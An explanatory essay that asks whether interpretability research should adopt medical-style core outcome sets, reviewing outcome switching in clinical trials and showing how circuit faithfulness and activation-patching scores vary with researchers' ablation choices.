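# Should interpretability research adopt agreed core outcome sets?

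## Core outcome sets and how interpretability methods are tested

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind most modern AI. It studies what information a network holds while it works and which of its parts produce a given output. Researchers have developed many methods for this, and they largely choose their own measures of success for each paper. Clinical research had the same problem decades ago. Researchers testing treatments for the same disease measured different outcomes, or measured the same outcome in different ways, and some published only the results that came out well. An outcome is whatever a study measures to judge whether a treatment works, such as pain after six weeks. Medicine responded in part by developing core outcome sets, which are agreed minimum lists of outcomes that every study in an area should measure and report.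 Whether interpretability researchers should agree on such a list depends on what the lists have done for medicine and how similar the two fields are.

### Core outcome sets in medicine

*The COMET Handbook* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2017), a guide for people who develop core outcome sets, illustrates how widely outcomes vary between trials. It cites a survey of 10,000 controlled trials involving people with schizophrenia, which found 2,194 different measurement scales, and a review of cancer trials in which more than 25,000 outcomes appeared only once or twice. Anyone pooling such trials has to leave many of them out. Selective reporting, in which investigators choose which measured results to publish or stress after seeing them, adds to the problem, and statistically significant outcomes are more likely to be reported in full.

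*Developing core outcome sets for clinical trials* (Williamson, Altman and colleagues, 2012) describes a core outcome set as a minimum. Investigators always collect and report the core outcomes, and continue to explore any others that interest them. They would normally choose a trial's primary outcome, the one that matters most to its question, from the set. A team that chooses a primary outcome from outside the set, or doesn't use the set at all, should explain why.

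Developers of core outcome sets separate what to measure from how to measure it. Anxiety, for example, is an outcome domain, and the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale is one instrument for measuring it. Even with a fixed instrument, a trial can report each patient's change since the start or the score at the end, and can summarise the group by an average or by the proportion of patients whose score fell by more than half. Developers usually settle the domains before the instruments, and sometimes they find that no good instrument exists for a domain that everyone considers essential. That order matters for a young field because its members might agree that a property is worth measuring long before they agree on a formula for it.

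Rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints, has one of the oldest and best-studied sets. Kirkham, Boers and colleagues (2013), in *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years*, recount how it came about. During the 1980s researchers realised that their customary measures rarely included anything patients themselves reported, that some barely moved when the disease did, and that others duplicated one another. American trials also measured different outcomes from European ones. A conference in 1992 began the work of agreeing on a common list, and in 1994 the World Health Organization and the International League of Associations for Rheumatology ratified it:

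- tender joints
- swollen joints
- pain
- the physician's global assessment, an overall rating of the disease
- the patient's global assessment
- physical disability
- acute phase reactants, which are blood markers of inflammation
- in trials lasting a year or more, radiographs of the joints to show damage

These are domains, and investigators continued to measure them with a variety of instruments. For example, *Magnet therapy for the relief of pain and inflammation in rheumatoid arthritis*, a trial plan, adopts the seven measures that do not need radiographs, but the investigators could not arrange for a rheumatologist to examine every participant repeatedly. They planned instead to have participants count their own tender and swollen joints using drawings of the body, a technique that earlier research had validated. A reviewer can compare this trial with one in which rheumatologists did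 the counting only by assuming that patients and doctors count alike.

### What interpretability methods claim, and how researchers score them

A neural network turns an input into an output through successive layers of numerical activity. Most of the methods discussed here belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies this activity directly. Much of the work in this branch uses four families of methods.

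A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's activity at some point. Researchers use probes to support the claim that the network encodes the property there, and usually score them by their accuracy on unseen examples. High accuracy does not show that the network uses the information. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list confusing correlation with causation as the typical pitfall of probing.

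Researchers who study circuits make the stronger claim that a particular subset of a network's components carries out one behaviour. They usually score this by faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. They often test it by suppressing everything outside the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model that learns to represent a network's internal activity using a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as a place name or a tone of voice. They score SAEs on how accurately the features rebuild the original activity and how few of them are active at once.

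Steering means changing a network's internal activity to alter its output in a chosen direction, such as making its replies more polite. Researchers claim that the altered activity controls the trait, and they usually score steering by how far the output changes.

Much of the evidence for such claims comes from ablation and activation patching. In ablation, researchers replace the activity of part of a network with a reference value to see what changes. Activation patching is a form of ablation that takes the reference value from the same network's activity on a different prompt.

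A researcher might study a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". She suspects that one attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones, passes on which landmark the sentence is about. She measures the gap between the model's raw scores for "Paris" and "Rome", which is 4 in this example. She then replaces the head's activity with its average over many unrelated prompts and runs the model again. If the gap falls to 1, ablating the head in this way has removed 3 of the 4 points.

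For activation patching she needs a second prompt, say "The famous building is in the city of", on which the model favours neither city and the gap is 0. She can now run the Eiffel Tower prompt and insert the head's activity from the vague prompt. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, define the resulting score as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S}))$$

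where $f$ is the network, $x$ the prompt, $S$ the component under test, $\tilde{h}_S$ the replacement activity and $M$ the measure, here the gap between the two cities. A large value suggests that the behaviour needs the head. But she can also work in the opposite direction, running the vague prompt $x'$ and inserting the head's activity from the Eiffel Tower prompt. This is how Lan and colleagues define activation patching, and in the same notation their score is

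$$\Delta_S = M(f(x'_{S \leftarrow h_S(x)})) - M(f(x'))$$

A large value here suggests that the head is enough to bring the answer back.

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose another head carries the same information as a backup. Inserting vague activity into the Eiffel Tower run may then lower the gap only from 4 to 3.5, an effect of 0.5, while inserting the Eiffel Tower activity into the vague run raises it from 0 to 3, an effect of 3. Both figures are correct, and both would be reported as activation patching results. Barez and colleagues point out that such redundancy is common in real networks. A reader who sees 0.5 in one paper and 3 in another therefore cannot assume that the papers disagree about the head. In the terms used for core outcome sets, the papers may be measuring the same domain with different instruments.

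### Three remedies that are easy to confuse

Proposals for better practice often fail to distinguish between a core outcome set, a reporting format and pre-specification. To see how they differ, suppose a researcher trains an SAE and measures its reconstruction error, sparsity, usefulness for steering and stability, meaning whether a second training run finds the same features. The first three results are acceptable, but the second run finds largely different features.

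A reporting format is a fixed list of what a paper must state about its methods and results, whatever it measured. It would require her to give her training settings and put error bars on the results she shows, but it would let her leave out the second run. The checklist at the end of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is an example. It covers whether the paper gives enough detail about training and testing for a reader to understand the results, and whether it reports error bars or something equivalent, but it does not prescribe a particular metric.

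A reporting format can also require papers to explain their reasoning. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want any interpretability paper that makes a causal claim to say so, name the strategy that supports the claim, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They audited ten papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions. Five offered a score such as faithfulness as causal support without distinguishing the two. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the figures are weak evidence about the field at large. Their follow-up audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but its coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed one.

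Pre-specification is a dated public record of outcomes and analyses, made before the results are known. If the SAE researcher had listed stability in her plan, anyone could have compared the plan with the paper and noticed that the paper left it out. A difference between the outcomes a study specified in advance and those it reports is called outcome switching. But pre-specification would not have required her to list stability. Some interpretability researchers already pre-specify their work. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how far the evidence for circuits survives reasonable changes in the analysis, followed a timestamped plan that was placed in a public code repository before the main experiments began.

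If a core outcome set included stability, every researcher who trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in the area it covered would have to measure stability and publish the result. But there are several ways to decide whether two features from different runs count as the same, and researchers could choose the most flattering one unless the set specified which one to use.

Existing schemes for AI combine these elements. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI model evaluations, requires evaluators to report what evidence would have changed their conclusions. For full credit, they must also report whether they had pre-registered that interpretation. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, combine pre-registration and reporting in one protocol for AI evaluations. The "explainability card" in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) pairs a description of a method with a section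 of measured results. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether "standardisation" works without first identifying which of these elements a scheme standardises.

### The proposal, and the case for caution

Under the proposal, interpretability researchers would agree on a core outcome set and publish their results in a shared reporting format. Supporters can hope for two benefits.

One possible benefit is less selective reporting. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often present results on carefully selected examples, or on tasks where a method does well, and may not report failures. They also find that many papers lack adequate baselines. The null baseline is especially useful. It runs the same method where there should be nothing to find, such as on an untrained network with random weights. If the method produces equally attractive explanations there, its results on a trained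 network are much weaker evidence. A core set could make some of these tests compulsory.

The other hope is that core outcome sets would make results comparable. SAEs, circuits and steering vectors can all steer a model's output, but researchers usually score SAEs on reconstruction, circuits on recovery of a behaviour, and steering vectors on change in behaviour, so readers cannot tell from the published numbers which steers best. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper then showed that each was partly right and that their experimental methods had made them incomparable. Common outcomes might have exposed the mismatch sooner, but they would not have supplied the framework that reconciled the two accounts.

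The opposing concern is that a core set would make measures standard before they are good enough. In particular, they may lack construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the property it is named after. Interpretability researchers are less certain of what they are measuring than rheumatologists, who could disagree about who should count swollen joints but knew what a swollen joint was. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of method, including SAEs and probes, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and finds that none currently meets all three standards. Lan and colleagues favour common guidelines but want them to stay open to revision so that the field does not lock in its assumptions too early. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

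Experience with rheumatoid arthritis gives some support to this worry. Uptake, the share of eligible studies that measure the outcomes in a core set, eventually rose to just over 80% of trials, according to the COMET Initiative's *COS Uptake*. Revising the 1994 set proved harder. A 2002 workshop on patients' perspectives identified fatigue as a major outcome, but when Kirkham and colleagues wrote in 2013, neither the American nor the European professional body had ratified an update. Only 4 of the 19 trials in their sample published since 2007 had reported fatigue, although trials using the 1994 set were free to measure it.

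As of December 2026, interpretability has partial proposals but no core outcome set agreed by a medical-style consensus process, in which researchers and the people who rely on their results vote on a list under rules fixed beforehand. Barez and colleagues count the lack of standardised evaluation among the field's persistent problems and offer five dimensions of evaluation as a starting point. In the neighbouring field of explainable AI for medicine, *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* sets out 14 items with suggested metrics, drawn from a qualitative study and recent literature. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) mentions the closest equivalent to the medical procedure, a Delphi exercise then in progress on standards for AI evaluation in general. In a Delphi exercise, experts answer a survey in repeated rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's.

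## Outcome switching in medical trials

Selective reporting is easier to study in medicine than in interpretability because clinical trials have a dated plan that anyone can compare with the paper. Investigators write a full plan, called a protocol, and enter its main points in a public registry. Since 2005, an international committee of medical editors has required investigators to register a trial before enrolling patients if they want to publish in members' journals. The plan names one or more primary outcomes and usually several supporting ones, called secondary outcomes.

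### How choosing among outcomes misleads

Investigators usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. This means that if the treatment did nothing, a difference at least as large would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time. The 5% applies to a single outcome chosen in advance. Suppose that investigators instead measure eight independent outcomes of a treatment that has no effect. Each outcome has a 95% chance of coming out non-significant, so the chance that at least one is significant is

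$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

If 100 teams ran such a trial and each published its most significant outcome as though it had planned to, about 34 papers would report an effect. If each team reported only one outcome chosen in advance, about five would. Some of the 34 would report harm. If the teams looked only for benefit, about 18 would find it ($1 - 0.975^8$), compared with two or three if each tested a single outcome.

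Outcomes in the same trial are rarely independent, and correlation lowers these figures. People whose pain eases tend to sleep better, so if the treatment group happens to include more people who would have recovered anyway, both outcomes improve. The chance of at least one significant result falls from 34% to about 25% if every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.5 and the test statistics are normally distributed. If all eight outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chance would be 5%, the same as for a single outcome.

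The error carries over when reviewers pool trials, because the pooled data lack the disappointing outcomes. Howard, Scott and colleagues (2017), in *Outcome reporting bias is a problem in high impact factor neurology journals*, cite an earlier study of 42 pooled analyses with significant results. Eight were no longer significant after adjustment for this bias, and another 11 had overestimated the treatment's effect by more than 20%.

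### The forms of outcome switching

A trial's registry entry might give the primary outcome as the share of patients whose pain score on a named questionnaire halves within six weeks, and list physical function as a secondary outcome. The published paper can depart from this plan in at least seven ways. The counts in the table come from Howard and colleagues, who compared 180 trials in three leading neurology journals with their registry entries.

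| Form | What appears in the paper | Cases found by Howard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demotion | Pain is a secondary outcome | 10 |
| Omission | Pain is missing | 38 |
| New primary outcome | Sleep quality, absent from the plan, is the primary outcome | 61 |
| Promotion | Physical function is the primary outcome | 18 |
| Changed timing | Pain at twelve weeks | 53 |
| Changed definition | The share of patients whose pain score fell by a third | Not counted separately |
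| Changed instrument | Pain on a different questionnaire | Not counted separately |

A single paper can combine several of these. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) describes a trial of an ultrasound treatment for tremor. The registered primary outcome was the severity of complications at the time of the procedure, and the secondary outcome was a tremor score over about twelve months. In the trial's published paper, the primary outcome was the change in hand tremor after three months. The investigators had omitted the registered primary outcome, promoted a secondary one and changed its timing.

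The mix of outcome changes differs between samples. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, sampled 389 registered trials from all areas of medicine and found that 130 had changed a primary outcome. In 66 of these, the registered outcome was missing or no longer labelled as primary, and 40 had a new primary outcome. Only one trial had promoted a secondary outcome to primary. A core outcome set would mainly address omission, and only for the outcomes on its list.

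### One trial, eight definitions of bleeding

Changes to an outcome's definition are hard to spot because its name stays the same. In *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching*, Kahan and Jairath (2018) tested how much such changes can matter by reanalysing TRIGGER, a trial of blood transfusion for people with bleeding in the upper gut. The trial compared hospitals that transfused patients when their haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, fell below 10 grams per decilitre (a liberal policy) with hospitals that waited until it fell below 8 (a restrictive policy).

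The main clinical outcome was further bleeding, which investigators can define in eight ways by making three choices with two options each. They can count both bleeding that never stopped and bleeding that restarted, or only bleeding that restarted. They can require a doctor to see the bleeding directly, for example through an endoscope, or also accept a clinician's judgement from the symptoms. Finally, they can count bleeding until the patient leaves hospital or until day 28.

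For each definition, Kahan and Jairath calculated an odds ratio comparing further bleeding under the restrictive policy with further bleeding under the liberal one. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and lower values favour the restrictive policy. When they counted both kinds of bleeding in hospital and accepted clinical judgement, 18 of 403 patients under the restrictive policy had further bleeding, against 31 of 532 under the liberal one. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds ratio was 0.94 (p = 0.89). When they counted only restarted bleeding that a doctor had seen in hospital, the numbers fell to 3 and 14, and the odds ratio was 0.23 (p < 0.001). Five of the eight definitions gave a significant result.

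An investigator who was free to choose the definition afterwards could therefore have reported either strong evidence or almost none. There is no sign that the TRIGGER team chose its definition this way. The one it had specified gave an odds ratio of 0.50, in the middle of the range. All eight estimates favoured the restrictive policy, so the definition affected the strength of the evidence but not its direction. The most striking result depends on only 17 patients, and this is one trial, designed mainly to find out whether a larger one was feasible. Still, it shows how much freedom a phrase like "further bleeding" gives investigators to choose a definition. Kahan and Jairath suggest that investigators could remove this freedom by publishing in advance the computer code that will derive the outcome from the trial's database.

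### How common discrepancies are

Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 studies that had checked papers against trial registries. In the median study, 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. The median was 41% in the six studies that used the entry registered before the trial began, and 26% in the 18 that used the entry as it stood on the day of the search. Jones and colleagues infer that investigators often edit the entry later to match the paper, which hides the switch from anyone who reads only the latest version.

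The largest meta-analysis, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, covers 89 articles. It estimates that, on average, 29% to 37% of studies have at least one primary-outcome discrepancy and 50% to 75% have at least one secondary-outcome discrepancy. Rates in individual samples vary far more. A similar new study would be expected to find a rate between 10% and 68% for primary outcomes and, according to *Discrepancy review*, between 13% and 95% for secondary ones.

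Cancer drug trials are near the low end of the range for outcome switching. *Outcome switching in randomized controlled oncology trials reporting on surrogate endpoints* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) found switching in 39 of 216 trials published in 2015, or 18%, and about half of those cases were minor, such as a reworded outcome. Trials of COVID-19 drugs did much worse. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* (Kapp, Esmail and colleagues, 2022) found inconsistent primary outcomes in 104 trials, or 49%, and only 16 of the 104 papers disclosed the change. The same study compared 78 preprints with their later journal versions and found no major improvement on most points of reporting.

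### COMPare and the journals' response

Researchers usually count discrepancies years after publication. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tried to correct them as the trials appeared. They covered all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting format under which authors should report every pre-specified outcome and declare and explain any change made after the trial began.

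For each trial, a researcher first looked for a protocol dated before the trial began. Only 29 trials had a public one, so for the others the team used the registry entry from before the start. The researcher listed every outcome in the plan, searched the paper and its appendices for each, and noted any reported outcomes that weren't in the plan. A second researcher checked the work and a senior academic then repeated it. This took one to seven hours per trial. If authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

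Authors correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes in the plans and 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial, and declared only about 14% of all the outcomes they added. The share of primary outcomes correctly reported ranged from 25% to 96% across journals, although the lowest figure is for the *BMJ*, which published only three trials in the period.

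The team decided that 58 of the 67 trials needed a correction and sent the journals a letter about each. The journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected all 20 letters it received, and *JAMA* rejected all 11. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted all five of its letters online. The *BMJ* posted both of its letters online and issued a formal correction to one trial.

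Editors at the *Annals* defended their resistance by writing that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship" and complaining that COMPare treated every change as bad science. Goldacre and colleagues replied that they had counted declared changes as correct. The editors also called registry entries outdated and vague, and said they preferred protocols. Goldacre's team also preferred protocols, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public one dated before the trial began.

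Editors at the *New England Journal* said that they had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, that they had no space for every secondary outcome, and that interested readers could compare the paper with the plan themselves. The team replied that authors had found space for many unplanned outcomes, and that the comparison takes hours. *JAMA*'s editors found the letters repetitive and short on detail. The team named the specific outcomes in its later letters, but *JAMA* didn't publish any of those either.

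The *New England Journal* also disputed COMPare's accuracy, giving reporters a list of six supposed errors in its assessment of one hepatitis C trial. The team rejected all six. In one case the editors had mistaken a result from the fourth week of treatment for a result four weeks after treatment ended. The team acknowledges two coding errors among 756 discrepancies. That error rate deserves some caution because the team was judging complaints about its own work, but it published every coding sheet, so anyone can check them.

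In a companion paper, also called *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) analyse the replies of 20 teams of trialists to the published letters. Some said that they had not meant to manipulate anything, or that the discrepancies made no difference to the main result. CONSORT makes no exception for either case. Others raised harder questions. The investigators of PATHWAY-2, a trial of blood-pressure drugs, argued that they had listed all their outcomes before unblinding, when investigators learn which patients received which treatment. Goldacre and colleagues answered that authors must declare any change made after the trial began, and that this trial had several conflicting sets of outcomes on record. The trialists have a point about bias, because investigators who can't yet compare the treatment groups can't choose outcomes based on the results. But readers can't judge whether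 a change was biased unless they are told about it.

Another team objected that COMPare counted each time point as a separate outcome. The team's trial had measured depression and anxiety repeatedly over two years, and COMPare recorded 21 undeclared outcomes. The rule makes sense because an investigator with six time points could report only the best one. It also means the total of 365 includes many repeated measurements of the same thing.

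### Whether switches favour significant results

Switching inflates the evidence only if investigators choose outcomes based on the results. Howard and colleagues counted a switch as favouring significance if a significant outcome was primary in the paper but not in the registry, or if a non-significant primary outcome had disappeared or become secondary. They could judge 82 of their 180 discrepancies, and 54 of these (66%) favoured significance. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026), a review based on a non-systematic search, cites a 2009 study by Mathieu and colleagues in which the figure was 19 out of 23. Jones and colleagues summarise eight studies of this question, in which the median was 50%. They think this is probably too low, because in some studies the effect of the change could not be assessed in as many as half of the trials.

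These percentages are hard to interpret because nobody knows what percentages honest changes would produce. If a treatment works, most outcomes in its trial may be significant, and in that case even an innocent switch to a new primary outcome will usually count as favouring significance.

Better evidence comes from studies that followed trials from protocol approval to publication. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* (Dwan, Gamble and colleagues, 2013) reports three such studies, in which the odds of full reporting were 2.2 to 4.7 times as high for significant outcomes as for non-significant ones. If investigators fully reported half of their non-significant outcomes, these ratios would mean that they fully reported 69% to 82% of the significant ones.

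Among the 338 trials for which Chen and colleagues could calculate an effect, those with a changed primary outcome reported effects 16% larger on average (95% confidence interval 4% to 27%). When they left out trials with more than two treatment groups, the difference shrank to 4%, which could easily be chance. The size of the exaggeration is therefore much less certain than the preference for reporting significant outcomes.

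### Why a discrepancy alone does not prove bias

Investigators sometimes have good reasons to change an outcome. Suppose a heart trial plans to compare deaths after one year. Halfway through, the investigators see that few patients in the trial as a whole have died, so they extend the follow-up to two years without comparing the groups. This doesn't raise the chance of a false positive, but it would if they had compared the groups after one year and extended the trial because they found no difference. The registry entry and the paper could look identical in both cases. As Prieto and colleagues point out, readers need evidence of when and why the investigators made the change, and what results they had at the time, to tell the two cases apart.

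Some discrepancies are just poor record-keeping. In the studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed, a median of 15% of registry entries had an undefined or unclear primary outcome, so researchers often had to guess whether it had changed. The prevalence figures also mix undisclosed changes with disclosed ones. The 2023 meta-analysis was meant to estimate undisclosed discrepancies, but 57 of its 89 articles gave no information on disclosure.

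Estimates fall sharply when researchers try to judge whether outcome reporting was biased. In *Selective outcome reporting in randomised controlled trials including participants with stroke*, Syed, Martin and colleagues (2023) compared trial reports with registry records and protocols to assess whether the results had influenced which primary outcomes appeared. According to Prieto and colleagues, Syed and colleagues judged 110 of 123 trials to be at no risk of this bias and only six to be at high risk. However, they had started with a sample of 600 trials and could find no registry entry or protocol for the other 477. Investigators who leave a usable public record may well be more careful than those who don't.

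## How much interpretability scores depend on the researcher's choices

The TRIGGER team could have defined further bleeding in any of eight ways. Circuit researchers have at least as much freedom when they measure faithfulness. Two teams can get very different scores for the same circuit in the same network because they suppressed the rest of the network differently.

### One circuit, two scores

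A common version of the score compares three runs of the network. In the first, the full model runs normally. In the second, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, so that the circuit works alone. In the third they ablate everything, which gives a floor. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

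where $m$ is a measure of the behaviour averaged over many prompts, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit alone and $\emptyset$ is the fully ablated model. A score of 0% means that the circuit does no better than the floor, and 100% means that it matches the full model.

In an invented example, two researchers test a circuit that is supposed to explain why a model gives "Paris" a higher raw score than "Rome". Both measure the gap between the two scores. One uses mean ablation, which replaces activity with its average over many prompts. The other uses resample ablation, which inserts activity from a different prompt, as in activation patching.

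| Invented example | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Circuit alone | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Everything ablated | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Faithfulness | 83% | 50% |

The first score is $(3.4 - 0.4)/(4.0 - 0.4) \approx 83\%$ and the second is $(2.0 - 0.0)/(4.0 - 0.0) = 50\%$, although the circuit is the same in both columns. Average activity preserves what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the next word should be a city, and the circuit may rely on that information. Activity from one other prompt can carry information about a different landmark, which works against the right answer.

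Researchers also choose the floor. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same formula and sets the floor by ablating every attention head and every neuron. But its test of the circuit ablates only the later neurons outside the circuit, leaving the attention heads and early layers intact. Even an empty circuit could therefore score above zero, because much of the network would still be running.

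The score can also fall outside the range of 0% to 100%. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit scored 348%, while a circuit in another model scored 7%. The 348% score means that the circuit alone favoured one reading of an ambiguous sentence far more strongly than the full model did. This can happen when the full model contains parts that suppress the behaviour.

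### How researchers discovered the problem

Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) was, as far as they knew, the first systematic study of these choices. They restored one component at a time in runs on a corrupted prompt, and compared two ways of corrupting it. One adds random noise to the model's representation of the key words, and the other replaces the key words with similar ones, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum".

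Zhang and Nanda tested factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, a language model released in 2019. When they added noise to the prompts, scores peaked clearly around the sixteenth layer. That peak had supported an influential claim about where such models recall facts. When they swapped words in the prompts instead, the peak almost vanished. Across the settings they tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words.

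Zhang and Nanda also tested indirect object identification, the most studied task in circuit research. A model reads a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna". Earlier researchers had found a circuit of attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda checked 13 of these heads, using the probability of the right name as their measure. Each corruption method picked out a different set of six heads.

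Changing the measure also changed which heads looked important, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Some heads make the right answer less likely. If corruption has already cut the probability of the right name to 3%, restoring such a head can lower it by at most three percentage points, so its effect is easy to miss. The gap between raw scores has no such limit. When a harsher corruption cut the probability to 0.05%, the probability measure missed both heads known to lower the right answer's probability, but the score gap still revealed them.

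Zhang and Nanda recommended swapping words rather than adding noise, and measuring the score gap. Their main argument against noise was that it puts the network into states that did not occur in training. As evidence, they restored one group of heads that normally helps the model choose the right name, which recovered 104% of the score gap after a word swap but only 49% after noise. Some choices are therefore better than others, and a field could reasonably agree to drop the worst ones.

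Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, turned from finding components to scoring finished circuits. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Researchers had to make six decisions:

- how finely to divide the network, for example into layers, attention heads or neurons
- whether to ablate a component's whole output or single connections between components
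- what activity to put in its place
- whether to ablate at every word of the prompt or only at certain words
- whether to start from the original prompt and remove information, or start from a corrupted prompt and restore it
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

Two options for each decision would already allow 64 procedures, although some combinations make little sense.

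Miller and colleagues rescored the published circuit for indirect object identification. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's score gap, using a simpler ratio that doesn't subtract a floor. Ablating single connections instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially. Resample ablation gave a lower score than mean ablation, and ablating at every word also lowered the score. When Miller and colleagues kept to the connections and word positions the discoverers had specified, which is arguably the fairest test of the discoverers' hypothesis, the median score was well above 100%.

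The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. The original authors averaged the score gaps over all prompts and then took the ratio. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher figures. Suppose, as an invented example, that the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.0 and 0.5. The ratio of the averages is 85%, but the average of the ratios (75% and 500%) is 288%. In the real data, some single prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit behaved very differently from the model on many prompts despite a respectable average.

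The choice of replacement activity can decide the result, as tests of a second circuit show. Researchers had studied how a model recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the model's activity with averages, it chose correctly about a third of the time, as it would by guessing. When they instead used activity from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was zero because the model followed the inserted information. The circuit alone also scored zero with this replacement. This did not refute the original researchers, who wanted to find where recall happens and had not claimed a complete circuit.

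Miller and colleagues argued that the correct circuit can depend on the kind of ablation used, so not all of this variation is measurement error. They used tiny networks built directly from a known program, so nobody had to guess how the networks worked. One network calculated what share of the letters so far were x's. A connection in it carried only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Replacing activity with zeros destroys the position information, so the circuit needs the connection, whereas inserting activity from another input preserves that information, so the circuit can do without it. An earlier evaluation had marked three circuit-finding algorithms down for omitting such connections, but all three recovered the circuits perfectly when Miller and colleagues judged them by the kind of ablation the algorithms themselves used.

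Setting activity to zero therefore tests whether a circuit can perform the whole task, including working out where each letter is, while resampling tests whether it can perform the part that varies between inputs. A core outcome set that listed only "faithfulness" would not specify which of these to test, just as "further bleeding" was not specific enough in the transfusion trial.

### What later work has added

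Research since 2025 has confirmed the problem in newer models, with larger differences. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests all its circuits using activity from corrupted prompts, then retests some using mean ablation. On the task of completing a program's documentation, two circuits scored 0.00 under mean ablation, while a circuit from another model still scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well after the change of method generally kept most of the network's connections, which suggests that scores become more sensitive to the method as researchers remove more of the network.

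*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for deciding which connections to keep in a circuit, a choice that readers rarely notice. An automated method selects individual connections, but most circuit studies then keep every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one selected connection. The paper tests this looser rule against keeping only the selected connections, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to continue a sequence of words after its opening had reappeared. Both rules started from a core of connections that the method had selected under all five input conditions. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 62% across the models with only those connections in place, and from 51% to 99% under the looser rule. Switching to the looser rule raised the largest model's accuracy by 85 percentage points.

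The choice of ablation also affected one of Makou and colleagues' statistical conclusions. They tested whether connections found only with words of a certain frequency, such as rare words, helped most with those words. Under resample ablation they did, by a small but significant margin in every model. Under mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, which Makou and colleagues take as a sign that the advantage was an artefact. But in the three largest models the estimated advantage was at least twice as large under mean ablation, so it may have missed significance because the results were more variable.

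Some results depend much less on the choice of method because the effect is so large. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines models that learn from examples to add one to every sum, so that they answer 2 + 2 with 5. Ablating a small group of attention heads returned the models to ordinary addition, with 0% accuracy on the altered task and 100% on the ordinary one. The result was the same with zero ablation, mean ablation and a third method tailored to each prompt.

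Some researchers now test how much their results depend on their own choices. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments under mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value for a network. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how its reported effects change with the type of ablation. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that part of a stricter test was much harder to satisfy than the mean ablation it relies on, but argues that mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is.

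Changing the settings of a circuit search can also change which circuit it finds while barely affecting the score. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched a one-billion-parameter Llama model for the circuit that makes it complete a range of years with a later year. They used seven combinations of settings and measured how often each circuit's answer differed from the full model's. Six of the seven circuits had error rates of 19% or 20%. But one of these six had 28 connections and another had 10, and based on their reported overlap, they shared only three.

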